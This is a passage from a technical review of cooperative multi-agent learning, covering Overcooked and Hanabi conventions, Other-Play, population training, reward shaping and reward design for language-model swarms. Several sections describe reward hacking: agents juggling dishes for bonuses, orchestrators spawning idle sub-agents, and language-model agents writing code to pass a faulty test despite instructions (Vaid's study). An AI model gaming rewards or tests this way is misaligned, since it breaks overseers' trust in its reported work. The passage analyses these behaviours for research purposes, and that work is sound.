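| Pass on the right | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Cook alone | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Against a partner who chooses at random, passing on either side averages 46.7 points and cooking alone averages 53.3. Both cooks therefore shift towards cooking alone. As one does so more often, passing becomes even less attractive to the other, and once the partner always cooks alone, passing earns 40 points while cooking alone earns 80. Both passing equilibria are shadowed, because the score can fall to 0 if one cook departs from either of them, but never falls below 40 if one cook departs from solo cooking.

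Coordinating in a full kitchen game is easier than in this table's game because the cooks can watch each other and change their minds during play. But learning can be harder because a reward may arrive only after a long chain of correct actions. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) reports that agents trained with PPO and a central critic struggled to discover a simple assembly line in a three-cook version of Overcooked.

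The table also shows an exact tie between passing on the left and passing on the right, which both earn 100. Either convention works well for a pair that learns it, but the two conflict when a cook from a "left" pair works with a cook from a "right" pair.

### Conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi has many more ties of this kind. Swapping the card colours leaves the rules unchanged, and five colours can be rearranged in 5! = 120 ways, as *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) points out. A team in which a red hint means "play your newest card" therefore has counterparts that use blue or green for the same message and earn the same score in self-play. Chance determines which of them a training run produces.

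Hu and colleagues looked at what their agents did after each kind of hint and found that agents from different training runs could interpret the same hint differently. One agent used a hint of a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card. An agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card, a mistake that can lose the team a life.

Siu and colleagues collected published scores for two-player Hanabi, including these:

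| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (Simplified Action Decoder) | 24.0 | 3.0 | no figure |
| SAD with an auxiliary task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| Intentional AI (hand-written rules) | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

The three learned agents score almost the same in self-play, but their cross-play scores range from 3.0 to 22.5. Intentional AI scores about half as much as they do in self-play, yet nearly matches Other-Play when paired with people.

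These comparisons are rough because, as Siu and colleagues warn, test conditions differed between papers. The number of games and the pool of cross-play partners both varied. The three learned agents' cross-play figures exclude the worst of the 12 models in each group. With every model included, SAD's score is the 2.52 given earlier, and Hu and colleagues report 17.65 and 22.07 for the other two. The 9.2 comes from a separately downloaded model, not from the group that averaged 21.1. It is the rounded result of the 20-person test described earlier, which also produced the 15.8. Teams in that test kept their points after losing the third life.

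The auxiliary task is evidence of how much the learning process matters. It trains the network to predict whether each of its own cards is playable, discardable or neither. It changes neither the game's score nor the training partner, yet it raised cross-play from 2.52 to 17.65. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encourages agents to act on what they know about the cards, which leaves less room for private codes.

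### Other-Play

Other-Play, the method in the third row, addresses the ties directly. Self-play looks for the joint policy with the highest expected return $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$. Other-Play looks for

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\;J\big(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries, the relabelings of states, actions and observations that leave the game unchanged. The partner's policy after one such relabeling is $\phi(\pi^2)$. In Hanabi, each agent sees its own random rearrangement of the colours in every training game. An agent that gives red hints a special meaning then finds that its partner often attaches that meaning to another colour, so the code stops paying.

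Hu and colleagues illustrate Other-Play with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. A match on any of the first nine levers scores 1 point, and a match on the tenth scores 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 point with its training partner. A stranger who has also settled on one of the nine will match it one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Other-Play trains the agent to maximize this average. Each of the nine levers is then worth 0.11 and the tenth is worth 0.9, so the agent chooses the tenth.

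In Hanabi, adding Other-Play to SAD raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, and adding it to the version with the auxiliary task raised the score from 17.65 to 22.07. Self-play scores barely changed. In the test with people, one person played each deck with the Other-Play bot and another played it with the self-play bot. Other-Play scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two, though its teams still lost their third life in 45% of games. Despite these higher scores, Siu and colleagues later found that Other-Play was not a popular partner.

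Other-Play removes only the conventions that relabelling would change. One of the trained agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Rearranging the colours doesn't change that rule, so Other-Play doesn't remove it.

*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of the same limit. Two agents choose between levers in two rounds and earn a point each time they match. With three levers, they can choose at random in the first round. If they match, they both stay, and if they don't, they both move to the one lever neither has used. They always match in the second round, so they average 4/3 points. With only two levers, a pair that has just matched could agree to stay or agree to switch. Both plans work, and no relabeling of the levers turns "stay" into "switch", so two agents trained with Other-Play can still choose different plans.

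The onion table shows a different drawback of Other-Play. Averaged over both labelings of the counters, passing on the left earns 50 points and cooking alone earns 80, so Other-Play would teach the cooks to work alone. In a longer game, they could avoid this by seeing which counter their partner uses first, much as the lever players use their first round.

### Symmetries learned from the score

Other-Play needs a list of symmetries in advance. Muglich and colleagues have the agents learn the symmetries instead, and they also broaden the definition. Their "expected return symmetry" is a relabeling of actions and observations that turns any top-scoring policy into another top-scoring policy, even if it changes the rules of the game. They treat equal scores as a sign that an unfamiliar partner might have learned the other policy.

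To find these relabelings, each agent first trains several teams in self-play and freezes them. It then trains a relabeling to keep the frozen teams' scores as high as possible, and finally applies the Other-Play objective with the relabelings it has found. The results in Hanabi were large:

| Training method | Self-play | Mean cross-play | Median cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
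| Other-Play with all 120 colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
| Other-Play with 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

Other-Play did much worse here than in the 2020 experiments, which used a different learning algorithm. This is another reason for care in comparing cross-play scores between papers. Within this experiment, though, the learned symmetries closed most of the gap while lowering the self-play score by 0.3 points.

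In Overcooked V2, a version of the cooking game in which the cooks have different information, self-play scores dropped much more. They fell from 162.33 to 27.81, while the average cross-play score rose from 6.74 to 15.8. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners shrank mainly because the agents became far worse with familiar ones. The test used one kitchen and five agents per method, so it doesn't show how common this trade-off is.

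### Training with a varied population

The other main response is to let an agent practise with many different partners. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, write the usual objective as

$$J(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^p\sim\mathcal{D}_p}\big[J(\pi_\theta\mid\pi^p)\big]$$

where $\pi^p$ is a partner drawn from a population $\mathcal{D}_p$, and $J(\pi_\theta\mid\pi^p)$ is the team's expected return with that partner. The reward inside the expectation is still the ordinary team reward. Other-Play has the same structure, with relabeled copies of the agent's own partner in place of the population. Both methods change the partners over which training averages the reward, and neither changes what the reward counts.

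The choice of population therefore matters a lot. Even in a large group, agents that train together in random pairs learn from each other and tend to end up playing alike. Fictitious Co-Play, the method in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, avoids this by training in two stages. First, 32 pairs of agents train in self-play from different random starting points, and the researchers save three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. Then a new agent trains with all 96 saved versions, which no longer learn. These partners vary in their conventions because they started from different points, and in their skill because they were saved at different stages of training.

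Including weaker partners in training greatly improved the results. When paired with a model trained to imitate people, Fictitious Co-Play agents delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game across five kitchens, compared with 4.7 for agents whose training population contained only fully trained agents. With untrained partners, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0.

In the study, 114 human participants each played 20 one-minute games with a changing sequence of agents. Pairs with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than pairs with an agent trained by self-play, in a population trained together, or with a model of human play. After every two games, participants said which of the two partners they preferred, and they favoured Fictitious Co-Play agents over all three alternatives.

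This may be because of how the agents learned to use the pots. In recorded games in kitchens with two pots, people and Fictitious Co-Play agents used both about equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one. A pair that trains together loses little by always using the same pot. That habit becomes a problem only when a partner uses the other pot, and the Fictitious Co-Play agents trained with a varied population that included such partners.

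Later methods try to choose the population more deliberately. Maximum-entropy population-based training rewards the practice partners for differing from each other. Sheng and Paleja use a version of this bonus:

$$r^{\text{div}}_{i,t}=-\log \bar\pi^i(a^i_t\mid o^i_t)$$

where $\bar\pi^i(a^i_t\mid o^i_t)$ is the average probability, across the whole population, of the action that agent $i$ has just taken. An action that the population takes half the time earns 0.69, and one that it takes 5% of the time earns 3.0. Hidden-Utility Self-Play instead gives practice partners different private rewards. In both cases, the extra reward shapes the practice partners, and the final agent still learns from the team reward.

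COLE, which Yang Li and co-workers introduced in 2023, adds partners as training goes on. It records how well the existing strategies score with each other and uses those scores to find the ones hardest to work with. The next strategy trains mainly with those.

### Partners that adapt

Practice partners in these populations usually have fixed policies, but people change their behaviour in response to the agent. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) studied this in an Overcooked kitchen with three possible salads. Each salad needs an ingredient from each cook, so the cooks must agree on a recipe without talking.

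Agents succeeded every time with the partner they had trained with and 18.75% of the time with partners from other training runs. Some of these mixed pairs failed even though both agents had learned to make the same salad. The researchers take this as a sign that the agents had also developed arbitrary signals unrelated to the recipe.

Their alternative trains agents in layers. The bottom layer consists of hand-designed cooks, each committed to one recipe. A second layer of agents trains with these fixed cooks and learns to adapt to them. The final agent then trains with the second layer, which no longer learns. Since only one side is learning at any time, the two sides cannot invent a private signal together. The proof of this relies on several assumptions, including that the hand-designed cooks use no such signals and that a single policy can cooperate perfectly with every partner in the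 layer below.

The agents' behaviour depended closely on their practice partners. Agents in the second layer learned to wait until the fixed cook had revealed its recipe. The final agent, which practised with partners that waited, learned to lead, committing to a recipe first in about four games out of five. When its practice partners could make only some of the salads, but the task and team reward stayed the same, the final agent instead learned to pick up one ingredient and see how the partner responded.

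The agent succeeded in 82% of games with adaptive partners it had not trained with, compared with 63% when the same network trained only with fixed cooks. Those partners came from the same training procedure with new random seeds, so they were unfamiliar but not very different. A study with 25 people is stronger evidence. Their teams delivered a salad in 79.6% of games with the NestRL agent and in 52.0% with PACE, an earlier method for adapting to partners.

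### Steering towards better teamwork

A population can also fail because none of its teams has found a good way to work together. An agent that learns to play with 30 pairs of cooks who each work alone will not learn to pass onions. Sheng and Paleja try to fix this with influence-based steering. Unlike the methods above, it adds to the final agent's reward.

The method first trains a pool of teams with the diversity bonus and a second bonus for actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. A separate network then learns to recognise which team produced a given stretch of play. While the final agent trains, this network estimates how closely the current game resembles each team's play, and the agent earns a bonus when the resemblance shifts towards high-scoring teams. Suppose the pool has two teams with quality scores of 1.0 and 0.4. If the network at first gives the weaker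 team a probability of 80%, the estimated quality of the play is 0.52. If the two teams become equally likely a few steps later, the estimate rises to 0.70 and the agent earns a bonus proportional to the 0.18 increase.

Thirty people tested the method, ten playing alone with an agent and twenty playing in pairs with an agent. Steering scored significantly higher than both a maximum-entropy population and GAMMA, which generates practice partners from a learned model, in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. In a two-player kitchen that requires a long chain of handoffs, it averaged 251.4 points, against 217.0 for the maximum-entropy population and 173.7 for GAMMA. In the three-player version of Forced Coordination, the averages were 479.1, 435.1 and 423.0. With only ten teams per comparison, the study could easily have missed smaller differences in the other four combinations.

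Steering's advantage seems to depend on how hard cooperation is to discover. In simulations of Asymmetric Advantages, where two cooks can earn points more easily, plain self-play averaged 800.9 and steering 775.7.

### What remains unsolved

No population can contain every way a person might play. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* acknowledges that although 32 training runs were enough for these kitchens, a more complex game might need an unrealistic number. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) recorded 225 Overcooked games by 15 people and found that their play often differed substantially from a planning program's predictions.

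Tisnikar and colleagues also point out that an agent trained with a population usually learns a policy for one task, without a separate description of its partner that it could carry over to the next. They propose estimating what the partner can do by simulating the game under different assumptions and comparing the results with what happened. Their human data came from recorded games, so they have not yet shown that people play better with an agent that uses these estimates.

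Finding good teamwork is still difficult, even with extra rewards. In the three-player kitchen with the long chain of handoffs, every learned agent that Sheng and Paleja tested scored below a simple hand-designed strategy.

Averaging the score over more partners also leaves some behaviours tied. Biswas and colleagues note in the NestRL paper that an agent can do reasonably well across a varied population while ignoring its partner entirely. A third of the practice partners in Fictitious Co-Play are untrained, and an agent paired with one has to do most of the work itself. With a better partner, it may still walk past an offered onion, as in the solo kitchen, because the team's score can be the same either way.

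## What bonus terms added to the team reward do

Unlike practising with a wider range of partners, adding bonuses changes the reward itself. A bonus gives agents extra points for particular steps or ways of working. Designers mostly add bonuses because the team reward comes too rarely for untrained agents to learn from it. But a bonus rewards something other than the team's result, so agents may learn to collect it without improving that result.

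### Why a rare reward is hard to learn from

Serving a soup in Overcooked takes at least nine interactions. The cooks pick up three onions, put each one in the pot, take a dish, fill it with soup and deliver it. Suppose two untrained cooks act at random and have an even chance of completing each interaction before they undo their progress or run out of time. They would serve a soup in one game out of 512. In the other 511, the reward is zero at every step, so the updates don't favour filling the pot over walking into a wall. A bonus for putting the first onion in the pot would arrive in one game out of four.

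In a team, a useful action may also earn nothing until the partner does its part. In a kitchen like Forced Coordination, if each cook independently did its half of the job by chance in one game out of 20, the pair would serve a soup in one game out of 400.

Language-model teams have the same problem when training compares several attempts at one task. If every attempt fails, the rewards don't differ and the team learns nothing from them. If one attempt in 512 succeeds, only about 3% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. Zarov and colleagues, who trained the Avalon organisations, dropped any group in which all 16 attempts earned the same reward.

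### Points for unfinished soup

Suppose Carroll and colleagues' shaping rewards are 3 points for an onion, 3 for a dish and 5 for lifting a soup out of the pot. One soup then earns 9 points for its three onions, 3 for the dish and 5 for the lifting, which adds 17 bonus points to the 20 for serving it. A pair that fills a pot but never serves the soup still keeps 9 bonus points, although its score is zero.

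The loss is limited in that case because the pot soon fills. Rewarding a step that agents can repeat is more dangerous. If the dish bonus had no conditions, a cook facing a counter could put a dish down and pick it up again, earning 3 points every two steps. That would earn almost 600 points over a 400-step game, while three soups with all their bonuses bring 111. Carroll and colleagues require a soup to be cooking, which would limit this trick to short periods.

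Once the bonuses have faded to zero, juggling dishes earns nothing, and the agents can learn to stop. But a habit that doesn't lower the score may survive. Suppose the early onion bonuses taught A to fetch every onion while B stood aside. If B's help would not raise the score, the agents have no incentive to change this after the bonuses end.

Who receives the bonus also matters. If only the cook who puts an onion in the pot gets the 3 points for it, the game has mixed motives, even though both cooks still get the 20 points for serving.

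### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of bonus that agents cannot profit from collecting for its own sake. The designer gives every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that measures progress. When the game moves from $s$ to $s'$, the agents receive

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

in addition to the team reward. Suppose the potential is 3 while a cook holds a dish and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma=0.99$. Picking up the dish earns $0.99\times3-0=2.97$ points. Putting it down again on the next step earns $0-3=-3$, which is worth −2.97 after one step of discounting. The trick that earned almost 600 points now earns nothing.

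The same cancellation happens over a whole game of $T$ steps, because each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s^{t+1})-\Phi(s^t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s^T)-\Phi(s^0)$$

If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the game, only $-\Phi(s^0)$ remains of the total bonus. This term depends on the starting state, which the agents don't control, so the bonus shifts the return of every joint policy by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. If the potential counts onions in the pot and the game has a time limit, the bonus at the last step has to subtract the points for any onions still there.

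Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to several learners in 2011, proving that potential-based shaping preserves a game's Nash equilibria, such as A–A and B–B in the climbing game. As with a single learner, agent $i$'s return shifts by $-\Phi_i(s^0)$ whatever the agents do, so a change of policy raises or lowers the return by exactly as much as it would without shaping. This holds even if each agent has its own potential.

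But most cooperative games have several equilibria, and shaping can change which one the learners reach. Suppose agents A and B share a kitchen where cooking alone and passing onions are both equilibria, and each onion on the shared counter has a potential of 3. Early in training, a critic that still values every state at zero will credit B with 2.97 points for setting an onion there and with nothing for standing still. B then does it more often, A keeps finding onions within reach, and the two may learn that passing is faster. Without the bonus, B might have stopped putting onions on the counter before A learned to use them. A badly chosen potential could equally lead the pair away from passing.

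This effect comes from the critic's early errors. If an update uses the complete return to the end of the game, shaping only subtracts $\Phi(s^t)$ from that return. The subtracted term acts as a baseline, so the average update is the same as without shaping.

The guarantee also means that potential-based shaping can't favor one joint policy over another with the same return. In the two kitchens with 60 points, both pairs start from the same state and serve at the same steps, so their returns stay equal whatever the potential. Shaping may help a pair find the passing kitchen, but it can't make that kitchen worth more than the solo one. A designer who wants the passing kitchen to be worth more has to use a bonus that changes the order of joint policies, and loses the protection against agents that chase the bonus.

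### Reward programs written by a language model

Somebody still has to invent the bonus. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, gave this job to a language model. The model receives a description of the task and of the data that the simulator records, and writes a short program that awards bonus points at each step. Agent $i$ then learns from

$$\tilde r_{t,i}=r_{\text{sparse},t}+\lambda\,r^{(p)}_{t,i}$$

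where $r_{\text{sparse},t}$ is the shared reward for delivered soup, $r^{(p)}_{t,i}$ is the bonus from program $p$, and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight. The bonus can differ between the two cooks and need not come from a potential, so neither of the guarantees above applies.

To guard against bad bonuses, the researchers also reject programs that crash, behave randomly or award unlimited points. They train a team from scratch with each remaining program, then rank the programs by the teams' sparse return alone. A program that teaches cooks to juggle dishes ranks low because its team serves little soup, however many bonus points the team collects. The language model wrote four programs in the first round and four more after receiving their results. Each program's team trained for 21 iterations, in games of 200 steps.

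| Kitchen | Sparse reward only | Best program, round 1 | Best program, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The average return rose in all four kitchens, by 27% in Cramped Room and 65% in Asymmetric Advantages. It more than tripled in Forced Coordination, where a soup needs both cooks. In Coordination Ring, the team went from almost no deliveries to regular ones, but the size of the gain is unclear because the baseline figures disagree. The baseline has an average return of 13 but only 0.15 deliveries per game, which would be worth 3 points at the 20 points per delivery that fits every other figure in the table. Urgun and Gungor describe a nearly 12-fold increase in deliveries, but that ratio fits the returns, which rose from 13 to 153. The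 listed deliveries rose about 51-fold, from 0.15 to 7.65.

The baseline had no intermediate rewards, not even the hand-written ones that Carroll and colleagues used. The experiment therefore shows that bonuses help when training is short, which is unsurprising in kitchens where agents rarely make soup, but not that a language model writes better bonuses than a person. Picking the best of several candidates also favours lucky training runs, and the reported spread measures variation across evaluation games rather than across repeated training runs. Still, luck alone probably doesn't explain the largest gains.

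Between rounds, the language model also received three measurements of each team. Payoff imbalance compares the two cooks' total bonuses, $S_1$ and $S_2$:

$$\Delta=\frac{|S_1-S_2|}{|S_1|+|S_2|}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Bonuses of 30 and 10 give 0.5, and bonuses of 40 and 0 give 1. Incentive alignment is the correlation between the two cooks' bonuses from step to step. Action coupling measures how much one cook's action reveals about the other's at the same step, on a scale from 0 to 1.

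Action coupling rose in every kitchen, and payoff imbalance fell in Forced Coordination, where Urgun and Gungor suggest that a one-sided bonus would have left one cook with little guidance. But neither figure measures cooperation directly. Payoff imbalance depends only on who gets the bonus, so a program that rewards both cooks equally whenever A puts an onion in the pot has an imbalance of 0 and perfect alignment, even if B never moves. Action coupling would be low if B always stood still, because a constant action reveals nothing about what the other cook does, but it could still be high if B spent the game getting out of A's way.

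These measurements only inform the next round of programs. Urgun and Gungor base the final choice on sparse return alone, which they intend as protection against reward hacking. But this method can't distinguish programs by anything that sparse return doesn't measure. If one program produces the solo kitchen and another the passing kitchen, and both earn 60 points, they would rank equally.

### Paying a swarm to work in parallel

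Designers of language-model swarms, in which many agents work on one task at once, add bonuses to counter a tendency to work alone. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, introduces Agent Swarm, in which an orchestrator splits a task into parts and creates sub-agents to work on them at the same time. Zarov and colleagues report that the Kimi Team trained only the orchestrator and kept the sub-agents frozen, because it considered credit assignment across all the agents too ambiguous and unstable.

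The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

$$r=\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}$$

The performance term scores the solution. Without the parallel term, the orchestrator can settle into doing everything itself, which Moonshot's Kimi website calls "serial collapse". Two cooks can fail in a similar way if each learns to cook alone before they learn to pass onions. The parallel term encourages the orchestrator to create sub-agents, so that it at least tries parallel work.

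An orchestrator can easily collect that bonus by creating sub-agents that do nothing useful. Suppose a correct solution earns 1 point and every sub-agent earns 0.05. An orchestrator that solves the task itself and also creates ten idle sub-agents gets 1.5 points. Moonshot calls this "spurious parallelism" and added the finish term, which rewards sub-agents' completed work, to prevent it. If the designer moved most of the 0.05 to completed subtasks, ten idle sub-agents would add very little. The orchestrator could still collect the bonus by handing out ten trivial subtasks, because the finish term rewards completed subtasks whether or not they were needed.

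In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of training methods for such teams, Zhang (2026) writes that both extra terms fade to zero during training, leaving only the performance term. Carroll and colleagues' shaping rewards are also gone by the end of training. Zhang describes the parallel term as a reward for speeding up the work, whereas Moonshot describes it as a reward for creating sub-agents.

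The difference matters because more sub-agents don't always save more time. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer, and Gemini 3 Flash saved the most with a moderate number. Gao and colleagues attribute the savings to how well the orchestrator arranges the work, for example by avoiding repeated steps and needless waiting. Every orchestrator had the same choice of sub-agents and could not solve tasks itself. The results therefore describe the finished Kimi K2.5 in an unfamiliar system and can't isolate the effect of Moonshot's reward.

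*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a mode in which a lead agent creates teammates that share its files and can message each other. The training reward combines task performance, a collaboration bonus for delegating and communicating, and a penalty for slowness based on "derived latency". DeepSeek calculates this latency by mapping which pieces of work had to wait for which others, estimating how long each one takes, and adding up the times along the longest chain.

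Suppose the lead plans for 2 minutes, two teammates then work in parallel for 10 and 6 minutes, and the lead takes 3 minutes to combine their work. The longest chain lasts $2+10+3=15$ minutes, compared with 21 if one agent did all of it in sequence. The penalty therefore discourages agents from waiting for each other unnecessarily. But if a third teammate did 5 minutes of pointless work alongside the others, the total would still be 15, apart from any time the lead spent on instructions and replies. The collaboration bonus could still reward the lead for delegating to that teammate.

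Teams did better than single agents in DeepSeek's preliminary results. On ProgramBench, a set of programming tasks, teams had near-perfect results in 30.04% of attempts after eight hours, compared with 20.39% for a single agent. On the harder FrontierSWE v2, the average score after 20 hours was 32.90% for teams and 28.20% for a single agent. These figures compare the strongest configurations of each kind, not teams trained with and without the collaboration bonus, so they don't show how much the bonus contributed.

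Zarov and colleagues used a deadline instead of a latency penalty. A shared reward alone doesn't favour speed, since slow and fast attempts with the same result earn the same points. With a time limit, working in parallel raises the reward whenever it gets more done before time runs out. The limit rose from two hours to just over five during training. Two organisations that earn the same reward within the limit still rank equally, even if one finishes much earlier.

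The penalty for hiring too few specialists, like Moonshot's parallel term, depends on the number of agents rather than on how much useful work they do. The CEO agent could avoid it by hiring specialists and giving them nothing to do.

### Charging a swarm for its words

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, took a different approach. Their swarms get no bonus for sending messages, and the shared reward even makes messages slightly costly. All agents in a team run on the same model, nobody has an assigned role, and each agent decides for itself when to write to its teammates and when to read their messages. The whole team receives

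$$R=S\,(1-0.25\,c)$$

where $S$ is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the share of the team's token allowance that it has used. In one of the two tasks, each agent may generate 8,192 tokens, so a team of four has 32,768. If the team succeeds after using half of them, it earns $1-0.25\times0.5=0.875$. If it uses them all, it earns 0.75. A team that fails earns 0, however little it wrote.

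Jha and colleagues penalize token use only when a team succeeds, because a team that expected to fail could otherwise improve its reward by quitting early. The penalty's weight of 0.25 also ensures that a successful team gets a higher reward than any failed team, however many tokens it uses.

They considered two other ways to turn several agents' answers into one number. Leaving out the token cost, the three compare as follows:

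| Correct answers | Best answer | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 agents | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 of 4 agents | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 16 of 16 agents | 1 | 16 | 1 |

If the team reward sums the agents' scores, a team of 16 could earn four times as much as a team of four for solving the same problem, so larger teams would count for more in training. If it averages them, an agent raises the reward by being right itself, even if a teammate already has the answer. Jha and colleagues expect this to make agents solve the problem separately and then argue towards a consensus. If the team is rewarded for its best answer, an additional agent helps only if it improves the team's chance of success or saves tokens.

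The same formula can reward idleness. If one agent is sure to solve a problem with 6,000 tokens, the team's reward is about 0.95 when the other three agents stay silent and about 0.82 when all four use 6,000 tokens. This is sensible if the goal is a correct answer that uses few tokens, but it would be a poor way to train agents that a person expects to take part.

The token penalty can also affect training more than you would expect from its weight. Training compares eight attempts at each problem by subtracting the average reward from each attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight succeed, four using 40% of the token allowance and four using 60%. Their rewards are 0.90 and 0.85, which become about +1 and −1 after the division. The values would also be +1 and −1 if four attempts had succeeded and four had failed, all with the same number of tokens. Because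 the division removes the scale, a weight of 0.01 would have almost the same effect as 0.25 when every attempt succeeds.

Jha and colleagues tested the reward on two tasks with teams of four. In the first, each agent knows one number, and one of them has to submit the complete sorted list. Teams trained on the shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 13% when each agent earned a reward only for its own correct list. With individual rewards, agents increasingly waited to read their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many stopped sending. With the shared reward, each agent ended up announcing its number once in about 80% of teams.

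In the second task, the agents search a maze for an exit, and the team wins as soon as one of them finds it. Individual rewards did about as well as the shared one, since any agent can reach the exit alone and benefits from its teammates' reports. Success fell by 19 percentage points without messages. But before reinforcement learning, these agents had learned from demonstrations that included messages. Without that stage, a team had no significant advantage over four agents that had trained alone.

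Agents can learn to communicate without a bonus for it, at least when communicating helps with the task and they have some idea of how to begin (the first task's prompt included an example announcement). The evidence is limited to small models, two tasks and one training run per condition.

### A sentence about what counts

A description of the check can influence agents even without training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave language models programming problems with one faulty test that a correct solution could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests. Agents working alone broke this rule 7% of the time. In teams, 33% (133 of 408) broke it in the first round, before seeing any of their teammates' work.

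Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of the 68 agents that worked alone and received this sentence, 30 broke the rule, compared with 4 of the 68 team agents that saw an empty record and did not receive it. The agents were released models that had not been trained on a team reward for the experiment. Learning from the prompt that the check would accept a forbidden solution was enough to make many of them write one.

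## How a high score can hide poor cooperation

A team can earn a good score without gaming the reward even when one member contributes almost nothing, because a capable partner can make up for it. Suppose a person playing Counter Circuit with an agent puts an onion on the shared counter, and the agent walks past it. After 10 steps, the person gives up and starts making soup alone. Each soup takes 130 steps, so the person can make three in the remaining 390 steps, and the team scores 60 points. Researchers comparing agents would list those 60 points as the agent's result.

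The person's work also makes agents harder to tell apart. Suppose an idle agent adds nothing to what people score alone, and a helpful one adds 10 points. If solo scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 20 points, and a different group of ten people plays with each agent, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 9 points. A study of that size would often miss the helpful agent's advantage. Having everybody play with both agents removes much of this noise, but the idle agent's average score still comes entirely from its partners' work.

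### Required and optional cooperation

How far one partner can compensate for the other depends on whether the task requires cooperation or one member could finish it alone. Biswas and colleagues take this distinction from a 2016 paper by Zhang, Sreedharan and Kambhampati. Their example of required cooperation is Forced Coordination, a kitchen where one cook has the onions and dishes and the other has the pots and the serving area. If the agent passes nothing, the person on the other side scores zero, however fast they are. Their example of optional cooperation is Counter Circuit, a kitchen where one cook could finish the task alone.

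"Required" describes the minimum cooperation each soup needs, not how well the cooks work together. An agent that keeps its partner waiting at the counter for onions still meets the requirement, although its slowness lowers the score because nobody else can do its part.

In the kitchen where cooperation is optional, an agent can ignore its partner and still earn points. Training often leads to this because solo work shadows the cooperative equilibria, meaning that an agent that tries to cooperate earns less than it would alone if its partner doesn't do its part. To find out how often agents ignore their partners, researchers need a measure of cooperation that doesn't come from the score.

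### Counting useful handoffs

Biswas and colleagues' measure, constructive interdependence, uses a notation called STRIPS, which Fikes and Nilsson introduced in 1971 for planning programs. It describes a situation as a list of true facts, such as "the counter is empty" or "the soup is ready". Each action $a$ has a set of facts that must be true beforehand, $\text{pre}(a)$, a set that it makes true, $\text{add}(a)$, and a set that it makes false. Two actions by different agents $i$ and $j$ are interdependent if the earlier one makes the later one possible:

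$$\text{add}(a_j^{t_0})\subseteq\text{pre}(a_i^{t_0+k}),\qquad i\neq j$$

Suppose B sets an onion on the counter at step 40, which makes "onion on counter" true. A picks the onion up at step 47, which is possible only because that fact is true. B is the giver, A is the receiver, and the onion is the object that connects their actions.

The exchange is constructive if it is both goal-reaching and non-looping. Goal-reaching means that the object ends up in a state that is part of the goal, so here the team has to serve the soup that contains the onion. Non-looping means that B doesn't get the onion back in the same state later and A didn't have it in that state earlier. If A puts the onion in a pot and the team serves the soup, the exchange adds one to the count. It adds nothing if time runs out before the team serves the soup, or if A puts the onion back on the counter and B takes it again.

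The second condition can exclude real help. Biswas and colleagues give an example from a search-and-rescue task. A nurse hands a medical kit to a teammate to free her hands, then takes it back and treats a victim. The exchange was useful, but it counts as a loop because the kit returned to the nurse unchanged. They address this by recording "passed temporarily" as a separate state of the kit. The count therefore depends on which facts and states the researchers choose to record.

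### Four agents and four kinds of partner

Biswas and colleagues tested Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), maximum-entropy population-based training (MEP), Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) and COLE agents. All four had trained with varied populations, using the ordinary team reward. In Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination, each agent played with a copy of itself, with a model trained on human play and with people. In Counter Circuit, it also played with a scripted cook that always fetched onions and put them on the counter for the agent to use.

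The researchers recruited 36 students aged 18 to 31, nearly two thirds of whom had never played Overcooked. Five took part in a pilot, leaving 31 for the final study. After a practice round, each participant played 16 rounds of 60 seconds, with a different trained partner in each.

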